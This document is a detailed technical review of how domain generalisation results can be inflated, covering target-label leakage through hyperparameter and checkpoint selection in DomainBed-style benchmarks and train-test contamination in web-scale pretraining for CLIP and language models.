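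These times exclude pretraining, which took about 500 hours of GPU time for the original Chronos. TFT needed 829 seconds for 100 series, so an organisation that did the pretraining itself would save compute time overall only after forecasting roughly 220,000 series. This estimate is rough because the hardware may have differed. Users who download the published weights do not have to pretrain the model, and for someone with a few hundred series that is a large part of a frozen model's appeal.

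## Can tuning let the target domain in?

A model trained only on source domains can still score higher because of target data if a researcher uses that data to choose the hyperparameters, when to stop training or anything else about the model. The target examples don't update the weights, but their labels influence which weights the researcher reports.

### Choosing settings without a matching validation set

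Developers usually tune a model by holding back some of their data, training several versions with different settings and keeping the version that scores best on the held-back part. This works if the held-back data and the data the model will later receive come from the same distribution, but in domain generalisation they don't. For example, the learning rate that works best on photographs, paintings and cartoons may not be the best one for sketches.

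Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule using only source data can remove this problem entirely. Their theorem concerns checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Suppose one checkpoint labels a drawing "dog" and another labels it "horse". One possible target domain consists only of that drawing labelled "dog", and another consists only of that drawing labelled "horse". No checkpoint is best in both. The source data are the same in either case, so any rule based on them must fail for at least one of the two targets. Real targets are less contrived, and a rule can work well if the target differs from the sources in a predictable way, but that is again an untestable assumption about the target.

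Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat choosing hyperparameters as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. They call a domain generalisation algorithm incomplete unless its designers specify a selection method. They had found papers that did not explain how the researchers chose their hyperparameters, so readers could not rule out that the test data had influenced the choice. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) names three earlier studies in which, by its account, researchers tuned hyperparameters after looking at data from the unseen domain.

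### Three selection methods

DomainBed implements three ways to choose among trained models. On PACS with sketches as the target, they work as follows.

Pooled source validation trains each candidate on 80 percent of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, then selects the one with the highest accuracy on the other 20 percent of all three together. The method assumes that the target resembles the sources closely enough for the ranking to hold there too. Ben-David and colleagues' bound gives this assumption some support when the divergence between the domains is small.

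For each hyperparameter setting, leave-one-domain-out validation trains three models, each on two of the three source domains, and tests each model on the domain it skipped. It averages the three scores, picks the setting with the highest average and retrains with that setting on all three sources. This assumes that domains are like random draws from a larger population, so a setting that works on unfamiliar cartoons should also work on unfamiliar sketches. The method requires extra computing, and Zaveri (2026) describes another weakness in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. The trial models learn from two domains and the final model from three, so the best setting for the trial models may not suit the final one.

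The name "leave-one-domain-out" is also confusing because it is used in several ways. It often means the test procedure in which each domain takes a turn as the target, but *Causal Matching* uses it for tuning on the target. DomainBed's selection method always leaves out a source domain.

Oracle selection uses the labels of about 790 sketches that DomainBed keeps out of both training and testing. DomainBed allows 20 queries per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting. All the models train for the same number of steps and only the final checkpoint counts, so nobody can use the target labels to decide when to stop. Without such limits, a researcher could try thousands of settings or train on the target labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include oracle selection to measure how much results might improve with better selection, but they do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

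### What DomainBed found

The initial release of DomainBed ran nine algorithms on seven image collections. Five collections, including PACS and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from four locations), contain natural shifts. The other two contain artificial shifts, made by rotating or colouring handwritten digits. One of the algorithms is ERM, and the other eight are meant to improve on it. DANN, class-conditional DANN, CORAL and MMD align features across the source domains. IRM is designed to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every source domain. DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup blends images from different domains, and MLDG uses a training procedure meant to teach the model to generalise.

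For each algorithm and target domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study twice with fresh settings, starting weights and data splits, so that a lucky search would not decide the ranking. They trained 45,900 networks in all. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven collections, in percent.

| Algorithm | Pooled source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
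|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No algorithm beats ERM by a full point under any one selection method, yet ERM's score varies by 5.1 points across the methods. A paper that compared IRM under oracle selection (69.2) with ERM under pooled validation (67.0) could report a gain of 2.2 points, but the gain is 0.3 when both use oracle selection. IRM ranks eighth of nine under pooled validation and second under the oracle.

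Much of the difference between selection methods comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which colour predicts the label but the relation changes from one domain to the next. ERM scores 52.0 percent on it with pooled validation, 34.2 with leave-one-domain-out and 58.5 with the oracle. IRM rises from 51.8 to 70.2 when the oracle replaces pooled validation. On the other six collections the three methods differ much less, with ERM averaging 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7 percent respectively, and IRM is 1.8 points behind ERM even with the oracle. Target labels therefore help modestly on most of these collections, and much more where the relation between input and label changes.

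DomainBed's ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four collections, including PACS, where it reached 85.7 percent against 84.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), careful tuning and, on the rotated digits, more training data. They add that some of the older methods might overtake ERM with the same advantages. They found that earlier gains had often come from comparison with a weak baseline.

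### Has the ERM result held up?

Later work has mostly confirmed the result for methods that change the training objective, but methods that average the weights of several models beat plain ERM. The clearest example is SWAD, which averages the weights from many points in one training run. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list ten algorithms on five datasets under the standard procedure, and SWAD leads with 72.9 percent against 69.6 for ERM. When they changed the pretrained weights and, on the two largest datasets, tested each model on two domains, SWAD stayed first, but Fishr, which looks for invariance across domains, fell from third to just below ERM.

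Another method, DiWA, averages the weights of many separately trained models. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) built its DiWA baseline from 18 models trained during the hyperparameter search. Averaging them makes the result depend less on choosing the right model, but it requires training them all.

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) raised ERM's average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets from 64.2 to 68.9 percent, while the best earlier combination of methods reached 68.1. It uses source validation data to decide how long to train, then retrains on all the source data, including the validation part. It also starts from better pretrained weights and averages the weights over the training run. Averaging contributed most, since the score dropped by 3.0 points without it. ERM++ is therefore no longer ERM in the narrow sense, although it adds no term that compares domains.

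The results from 2026 are mixed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS scores for IRM, MMD and CORAL below ERM's 83.8 percent, and scores of 85.5 and 86.4 for the newer Fishr and SAGM. But ERM scored 85.7 in DomainBed, so Fishr's lead depends on which ERM result is used for comparison. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its method outperformed every competing method on three datasets when the pretrained network stayed frozen. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, with PACS photographs as the target, the method scored 95.0 percent and ERM scored 95.1.

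Outside image classification, ERM's record is weaker. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, using the same random search and pooled source validation for every method. On sentiment analysis, the best specialised method beat ERM by one point, 66.6 percent to 65.6. The best method on motor faults beat ERM by more than eight points, but the method that had done best on kitchen videos with sound was worse than ERM on motor faults. ERM is a strong baseline, but a specialised method can still do much better on a particular problem, and it is hard to know which method will do so before any target labels are available.

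### Leaks outside the selection step

A result can depend on target labels even when a program selects models by source validation, because people may have used those labels in decisions they made before the program ran.

The first way target data can influence tuning is through the search range. Suppose a high learning rate gives 97 percent accuracy on source validation and 70 percent on the target, while a low one gives 96 and 78. Pooled validation selects the high rate, so target accuracy is 70 percent. If the developer has seen these target scores in an earlier experiment and drops high rates from the search, the same program selects the low rate and target accuracy is 78 percent. Yu and colleagues point out that DomainBed can't prevent this, since users can set their own ranges.

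A narrow search range doesn't prove that target data leaked into tuning. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) searched only two learning rates, 0.00005 and 0.00008, which can simply be a way to save computing. Yu and colleagues themselves changed the range for MMD because its training loss would not fall otherwise, a problem they could detect without target data. Researchers should report why they chose a range, because the reason matters more than the width.

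Choosing the starting weights raises the same issue. Teterwak and colleagues compared four sets of pretrained weights for one network by average accuracy on the test domains, which ranged from 62.3 to 68.4 percent, and used the best set in ERM++. ERM++ scores 68.9 percent with that set and 67.6 percent with the customary weights. Both scores are well above the old baseline, so the choice of weights explains only a small part of the gain.

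Target data can also influence a selection rule while it is being designed. Zaveri separated designing the rule from testing it. For each target domain in VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri trained models with 64 hyperparameter settings and used all their target scores to design the rule. It keeps the 16 settings with the best pooled validation scores, subtracts each one's standard deviation across domains from its leave-one-domain-out average, and picks the setting with the highest result. Zaveri then fixed the rule and applied it to two new datasets with 14 target domains.

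Zaveri's rule beat pooled validation by 0.097 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine. In all 14 cases the setting it chose had a better robustness score on the source domains, as Zaveri intended, but this usually didn't help on the target. In a follow-up, Zaveri chose the best of ten rules on three datasets and scored it on the fourth. The chosen rule scored 0.425 points below pooled validation on average. Source-only rules may still be able to improve on pooled validation, but a rule's success on the benchmark used to develop it is poor evidence that it will work elsewhere.

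Early stopping gives target labels many more chances to influence the result. Liu and colleagues saved 51 checkpoints per run, so an oracle that could choose any checkpoint from 20 such runs would have 1,020 candidates instead of the 20 that DomainBed allows. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared the checkpoint chosen by source validation with the one that did best on the target in the same run. One network was 1.03 points below ERM with the source-validated checkpoint and 2.80 points above it with the best target checkpoint. The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on which data are used to choose the stopping point.

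Unsupervised domain adaptation has the same problem, because researchers often use target labels to select models. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that, in its comparison on two datasets, the results for all the rival methods came from the models that performed best according to target labels.

### One setting for several test domains

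The standard procedure allows a new tuning search for each held-out domain. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) follows this procedure, trying 20 settings with three random seeds each for every held-out domain, or 240 runs for a dataset with four domains. The final average can then combine results from four different settings, but someone who releases one model for unknown domains has to choose a single setting.

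Yu and colleagues tested how much an oracle gains when it must use one setting for several test domains, much as the cross-environment benchmark in reinforcement learning requires one setting for all environments. They used DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of photographs whose domains are backgrounds such as grass and water. They split each dataset's six domains into two groups of three, training on one group and testing on the other.

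Pooled source validation chose the baseline setting. The oracle chose the setting with the highest accuracy on K test domains together. With K = 1 it could pick a different setting for each test domain, and with K = 3 it had to pick one for all three. The K = 2 result is an average over the possible pairs. The table shows how many points the oracle gained over the baseline.

| Test domains | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
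|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

A single setting for three domains can't do better on average than the best setting for each domain, so the oracle's gain can only shrink or stay the same as K rises. On the first group of DomainNet it fell by 35 percent, from 0.82 to 0.53 points, and on the first group of NICO++ by about 42 percent, from 1.26 to 0.72. Some of the gain disappeared because the best setting differed between domains. With K = 3, the oracle's choice scored 10.81 percent on quickdraw, less than the baseline's 11.09, in exchange for better results on the other two domains.

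Testing on several domains therefore reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. The gains from target labels were small to begin with, and almost zero in the second group of DomainNet. But many papers claim improvements of less than a point, and a leak of 0.8 points could account for such an improvement. Testing on several domains also requires datasets with enough of them. Yu and colleagues could do it only for DomainNet and NICO++ in their new leaderboards, because the other datasets have only four domains.

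A precaution that takes less work is to choose the settings on one dataset and keep them for the rest. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chose the weights of its two extra loss terms by validation accuracy on PACS, then used them for every dataset and network, although separate tuning might have helped in some cases.

### What to do with a little target data

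Researchers disagree about whether oracle selection is realistic. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensors, reports oracle results but calls the method unattainable in real-world settings. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data, and puts the oracle results in its main text. Both can be right, because a company that ships software to hospitals it has never visited has no target labels, while a hospital that buys the software can label a few scans.

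Target labels are worth using when they are available. In medical imaging, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) found that even the best methods for choosing an adapted model without labels fell 3.7 to 7.5 points short of the oracle. But choosing hyperparameters may not be the best use of the labels, because the same examples can also train the model.

Wang, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, compared the two uses. The task was to mark which parts of a street scene are road, car, pedestrian and so on. The source images came from a computer game and the target images were photographs of real streets. They used a few labelled photographs either to tune one of six adaptation methods, which also learned from unlabelled photographs, or to fine-tune the source model directly. The table gives the percentage overlap between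 predicted and true regions for fine-tuning and for IAST, the best of the six methods.

| Labelled target images | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAST, tuned on them | 49.5 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuning on them | 34.7 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

Tuning on one labelled image brought each of the six methods, on average, to at least 95 percent of what it achieved with its best hyperparameters. More labelled images helped tuning very little, while fine-tuning kept improving and overtook IAST at about 40 images. Tuning is therefore probably the better use of a handful of labelled images, and training on them the better use of several dozen. These numbers won't carry over directly to classification, because each street image has a label for every pixel.

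A small labelled set can rule out very bad settings but can't separate good ones. If a model is right on 80 percent of sketches, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of about 4 points, so a one-point difference between two settings is mostly noise. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes a method for choosing which target examples to label so that a few labels better distinguish the candidate models.

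Researchers who want a realistic test without tuning on target data can use a separate validation domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserves one environment, neither a source nor the target, for model selection only, to imitate having limited information from somewhere closer to the place of use. A developer with data from five hospitals could train on three, tune on the fourth and test on the fifth. This still counts as domain generalisation, because no data from the fifth hospital is used for training or tuning.

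If target labels were used for tuning, the result is not zero-shot, even if no target example was used in training. An accurate description would be "trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons; 20 settings compared on 100 labelled sketches; tested on the other 3,829". Any rival method should get the same 100 sketches and compare the same number of settings, and one rival should be ERM fine-tuned on those sketches.

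## Is the target domain still unseen after web-scale pretraining?

A researcher can keep every PACS sketch out of training and tuning and still test a model that learned from sketches during pretraining. Most image models in this field start from weights pretrained either on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images or on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. DomainBed's rules cover only what is done after pretraining.

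Target data can enter pretraining in two ways. In sample contamination, the pretraining data include test images or near copies of them, such as a pencil sketch of a giraffe from the test set that also appears on a web page in the pretraining data. In domain contamination, they include other images of the same kind, such as thousands of pencil sketches that are not in the test set.

Sample contamination, where the test images themselves appear in the pretraining data, allows a model to answer from memory. A search for duplicates can find it but will miss domain contamination, where the pretraining data contains other images in the same style. In that case the model still has to recognise a drawing that was not in its training data, but a good score no longer shows that it can handle an unfamiliar style.

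### Starting from ImageNet

Yu and colleagues took a ResNet-50, DomainBed's standard network, pretrained on ImageNet's labelled images, and trained it on source domains in two ways. First, they trained only the last layer, which converts features into a class, so all the features still came from ImageNet. Second, they trained the whole network. The table gives target-domain accuracy in percent.

| Target domain | Last layer only | Whole network |
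|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, average of four domains | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| OfficeHome, photographs | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| VLCS, average of four domains | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| PACS, average of four domains | 67.3 | 85.3 |
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Training the whole network normally works better than keeping the pretrained features frozen when there is enough data, because the network can also learn new features. On OfficeHome, which shows 65 kinds of object as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, training the whole network scored 2.4 points lower. The network learned no features from the labelled source images that worked better on the target than those it already had from ImageNet. A high score on OfficeHome therefore mostly reflects ImageNet pretraining, and a new method could rise in the rankings just by preserving the pretrained features, without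 learning anything more general from the source domains.

The result on PACS is the opposite because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, and features learned from it are not enough for drawings. Training the whole network on photographs, paintings and cartoons added 31 points on sketches, whereas training on the source domains added nothing on photographs.

Yu and colleagues checked whether this pattern follows the target's similarity to ImageNet, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the features of two image collections and is lower when they are more alike. OfficeHome's photographs had an FID of 57 relative to ImageNet, and training only the last layer scored 5 percent higher on them than training the whole network. PACS sketches had an FID of 210, and training only the last layer scored 40 percent lower on them. Most of the other domains fitted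 the same trend.

Yu and colleagues also mention another explanation for the OfficeHome result. Earlier theoretical work by Kumar and co-workers found that training a whole network can distort good pretrained features, which hurts most when the target is far from the source. Under this explanation, the pretrained features have to be good but need not come from data like the target. The experiment shows that OfficeHome scores depend on pretraining, and the distances suggest that familiarity is a reason. Confirming that familiarity matters would require removing the familiar images from the pretraining data and training again.

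### Why self-supervised weights?

Yu and colleagues recommend using self-supervised weights, which are pretrained on images without labels, to compare domain generalisation methods. ImageNet's labels cover many of the same objects as the test collections, so a network trained on them has already learned much of the test task. A self-supervised network still learns from the photographs, but not which ones show, say, a chair.

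Pretraining without labels reversed the OfficeHome result. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, training only the last layer scored 43.4 percent and training the whole network scored 57.3, so the source domains now made a large difference. A vision transformer, a newer kind of network, showed the same reversal. With labelled pretraining, it scored 74.1 percent when only the last layer was trained and 73.5 when the whole network was trained. Without labels, the scores were 61.0 and 68.0. Changing the size or type of network did not remove the problem.

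Starting from random weights would be even safer, but most of these collections are too small to train a network from scratch. Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and reached 36.3 percent on PACS, compared with 94.3 percent for a CLIP model trained by the same method. The networks also differ in design, but that can hardly explain a 58-point gap.

Yu and colleagues checked their recommendation on DomainNet and NICO++, the two largest collections, where they could train from random weights. They ranked ten algorithms with each kind of starting weights. The ranking with labelled ImageNet weights correlated at only 0.26 with the ranking from random weights, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for the two self-supervised rankings. With ten algorithms these figures are rough, but the difference is in the expected direction. The method RSC ranked seventh with labelled weights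 and second with both kinds of self-supervised weights.

Self-supervised weights reduce leakage but do not eliminate it. They are still trained on ImageNet's images, so a target domain of photographs is not new to the model. They also lower accuracy, so someone who wants the best possible classifier has no reason to use them. Yu and colleagues accept this and recommend the strongest available weights for practical use, and weights with less leakage for comparing algorithms.

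### Near copies of the test images

The problem is larger for CLIP because its pretraining data come from across the web. Researchers study the problem with OpenCLIP, an open-source version trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for sample contamination in several test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 sketches of the objects in ImageNet. They found near duplicates of 3.1 percent of these sketches in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04 percent in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP was right on up to 69 percent of the sketches that had duplicates in LAION, and on 35 percent of those with no similar image there.

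This correlation doesn't prove that the copies helped. A typical, clear drawing of a cat is easy to recognise and also likely to resemble other drawings on the web. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and recorded how similar it was. They measured similarity by comparing the features that a CLIP model computes for the two images.
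2. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
3. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images and tested it.

After images similar to the test images were deleted, LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall. The deletions for six test sets together came to about 12 million of the 200 million images left after LAION's internal duplicates were removed.

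The experiment is good evidence against the idea that CLIP recognises sketches because it memorised the test images. But it removed only training images that closely resembled a test image, so sketches of other objects, or of the same object in another pose, could remain.

### Removing the whole domain

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same five researchers and two others, examined the reduced LAION collection from the earlier experiment. It found that at least 6.4 percent of the collection, about 11 million images, still consisted of renditions, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and other pictures that simplify the texture of what they show. The earlier experiment had removed the sample contamination but left most of the domain contamination.

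To remove it, they needed to sort the web's images by style:

1. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, along with 12,000 images from the test sets. Natural images are photographs or realistic computer graphics that keep fine texture.
2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and chose one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions.
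3. They set each classifier to select an image only when it was very confident, so that 98 percent of its selections on a validation sample were correct. The price was that the classifiers missed more than half of the images they were looking for.
4. They ran both on the 200 million images and kept 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They set aside the other 64 percent, most of it uncertain.
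5. They applied the same classifiers to the test sets, because these were mixed too. For example, of 1,000 images they checked in DomainNet's painting domain, 101 were natural images.

They then trained the same small CLIP model from random weights on several sets of 57 million images. The table gives its average accuracy in percent on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

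| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained only on clearly natural images, with renditions excluded, it did as well as before on natural images but lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. It scored 17.8 percent on renditions, compared with 39.6 percent for a model trained on a random sample of the web. The ratio between the two scores stayed roughly the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

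CLIP still generalised to some extent. It scored 17.8 percent on test sets with about 200 to almost 1,000 classes, where guessing would be right less than 1 percent of the time, so some of what a network learns from photographs also applies to drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that older networks trained on ImageNet generalised about as well, so they see no sign that training on more photographs solves the problem.

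Test sets that mixed domains had hidden part of the gap. The model trained on natural images scored 22.0 percent on "renditions" with the original test sets and 17.8 percent with the cleaned ones. The original sets included misfiled photographs, which are easier for a model trained on photographs to classify.

The experiment's main weakness is that the two collections may differ in more than style. The researchers didn't balance the objects in them, and people draw some things much more often than they photograph them, so removing renditions could also remove most examples of some classes. The steady accuracy on natural images makes this less likely to be the main cause, since the model had clearly learned the classes as they appear in photographs. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, and nobody measured their effect. The researchers tested only one pair of domains and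 one small network, although they expect the result to hold for others.

### Mixing photographs and drawings

With two clean collections, the researchers could control how much of each domain a model received. In one experiment, they used training sets of several sizes and varied the share of renditions at each size. A mixture gave the best overall result at every size. The paper's text puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, so the two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

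In the other experiment, they kept the number of natural images fixed and added more and more renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Photographs therefore teach features that are useful for drawings, but the model needs some drawings to make full use of them. A small number of renditions raised accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of photographs did.

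In the results above for training sets of 57 million images, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered the score on natural images by less than one point and raised the score on renditions by 23 points. A developer who knows that users will submit drawings therefore has good reason to include drawings in the training data.

### Has the model learned the domain?

A domain can be present in the pretraining data without the model having learned it well. Teterwak and colleagues investigated whether success after fine-tuning is predicted by the domain's presence in the pretraining data or by how well the pretrained model had learned it. They took the CLIP model pretrained on LAION-400M, fine-tuned it on the source domains of five DomainBed datasets, and tested it on the held-out domain.

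A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION predicted accuracy only weakly. When the test images were split by this similarity, the more similar images in PACS scored 97.2 percent and the less similar ones 95.6 percent. In VLCS, the less similar images did better, at 77.4 percent against 74.8 percent. The link may be weak because some of the similar web images had irrelevant captions, so the model would not have learned the right name from them.

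They then tried an alignment score, which measures how well the pretrained model already connects an image with its correct label. The score is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP computes for an image and for a phrase:

alignment(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

Here f(I) is the vector for the image, and g(T) is the vector for a phrase that names the correct class, such as "a photo of a giraffe". The dot denotes the dot product, and dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on how closely their directions match. Teterwak and colleagues found that the score, calculated before any fine-tuning, predicted accuracy after fine-tuning very well. Images with the lowest scores were almost always classified wrongly, and those with high scores were almost always classified correctly.

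They used the score to split the five collections. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and images scoring above 0.4, because these often contained the written name of the object. Of the rest, images scoring above 0.21 went into an "in-pretraining" set and the others into an "out-of-pretraining" set. They chose 0.21 because accuracy began to rise sharply there, though they call this choice somewhat subjective.

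The names are slightly misleading, because the score does not show whether similar images were in the pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why an image scores highly, and they found exact copies of some target images in LAION. "Well learned" and "poorly learned" describe the two sets better.

The table gives average percent accuracy over the five collections. MIRO and CLIPood are fine-tuning methods that keep the model close to its pretrained state, and MPA averages the weights over the training run.

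| Model | Well learned | Poorly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Model trained on every domain, including the target | 91.0 | 75.8 |

All the domain generalisation methods did much worse on the poorly learned images. Some of this drop is unrelated to pretraining, because the images are harder in themselves. They often show a small object in a busy scene, such as a car in front of a historic building, and the model trained with target data also lost 15 points on them. But the gap between that model and the best domain generalisation method grew from 6.3 points to 18.6, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone.

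On the well-learned images, some methods outperformed the model trained with target data. The best method scored 91.4 percent against that model's 88.5 on OfficeHome, and 98.1 against 97.8 on PACS. The frozen CLIP model also outperformed the model trained with target data on OfficeHome (88.9), PACS (98.5) and VLCS (95.9 against 93.8), so the advantage comes largely from pretraining. Fine-tuning on the source domains could also reduce accuracy. On the well-learned part of PACS, CLIPood corrected 70 of the frozen model's mistakes but introduced 179 new ones.

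The split is partly circular, since it uses the correct label and the same pretrained model that the methods start from. Frozen CLIP should do well on images that it already matched to their labels. It is more informative that fine-tuning on thousands of labelled source images did little to close the accuracy gap between the two parts. The split also worked for DINOv2, which learned from images without text. After the same fine-tuning, DINOv2 scored 97.1 percent on the well-learned part of PACS and 85.0 percent on the other part.

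Even on the poorly learned images, the best methods beat ERM by 10 points on average, and on OfficeHome CLIPood scored 63.9 percent, against 61.9 for the model trained with target data. The clearest failure was on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. On its poorly learned images, frozen CLIP scored 4.5 percent and the best method 24.9, while the model trained with target data reached 83.2. The task is therefore learnable, but the other models did not learn it from web pretraining or from photographs taken at three other locations.

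### The same problem in language benchmarks

Language models have both kinds of contamination. In sample contamination, the test questions are in the training text. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four public base models (language models that have only been pretrained). They gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test, with answers, although none of them was in its input. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this way.

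They then recalculated the scores, marking every reproduced question as wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The correction is strict, because a model might have solved some of those questions without having trained on them, but the results show that a high score doesn't require leaked tests.

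The counterpart of domain contamination is a training item that poses the same problem as a test item in different words, which is harder to find. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched for such equivalents in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its data. The search covered 1 percent of the pretraining text and all the data used for later training. It found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76 percent of the problems in a set from the programming site CodeForces. The usual filters compare strings of text, and none of those tested removed more than 6.5 percent of the equivalents.

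To measure the effect, the researchers split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy on the half not used for training rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. Accuracy on the related benchmark, TrueDetective, stayed at about 28 percent. They call such gains shallow generalisation because the gains extend to new items in the same benchmark but not to a related one. Training on items that were similar in topic but not equivalent gave no such gain.

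The evidence that the gain is limited to the reworded problems is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Random guessing on TrueDetective scores about 24 percent, so the problems may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. The gains did transfer on one of the three benchmarks, MBPP, where reworded problems raised accuracy on the untouched half from 46.4 to 53.6 percent and on HumanEval from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. On the third benchmark, a set of logic puzzles, reworded items gave almost no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy.

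The amounts in these experiments were much larger than in ordinary training. In a more realistic test, the researchers took half of the MuSR benchmark and included four reworded versions of each problem among 10,000 training examples, which they estimated to be the natural rate. All three models they tried were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other half than without the reworded problems. This resembles the result with renditions, since the training data included examples of the same kind as the test items but not the test items themselves.

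### Does it matter that the domain is familiar?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data creates an "illusion" of domain generalisation. On this view, broad pretraining includes the target domain in the training set without solving the problem of generalising to unseen domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also assumes that CLIP's training data covered most existing test domains, and calls for harder tests. Researchers can try to make a domain unseen again by having a trained CLIP model unlearn it.

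The opposing view is that coverage is the practical aim. An archive that wants to sort its drawings needs a program that sorts them correctly, whether or not it learned from other drawings. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as a fundamental objection to their own project, saying that developers can try to bring all common tasks into the training data and that models may be useful even if their generalisation is shallow. They accept this but reply that developers should then say openly that training and test data are not separate. They add that filling in between known examples, however well done, may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

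The two sides are mostly defending different claims. One is that CLIP generalises from photographs to drawings. The relevant figure for this claim is the 17.8 percent from LAION-Natural, which supports the critics. An ordinary CLIP score on a sketch benchmark can't support the claim, however high it is, because the training data contained millions of drawings.

A second claim, which most users care about, is that CLIP can classify drawings without any labelled examples from the archive. The relevant figure is the 39.6 percent from the random web sample, or the higher scores of larger models. The critics' experiments don't undermine this claim. The experiment that deleted near copies supports it, since CLIP kept most of its accuracy on drawings it could not have memorised.

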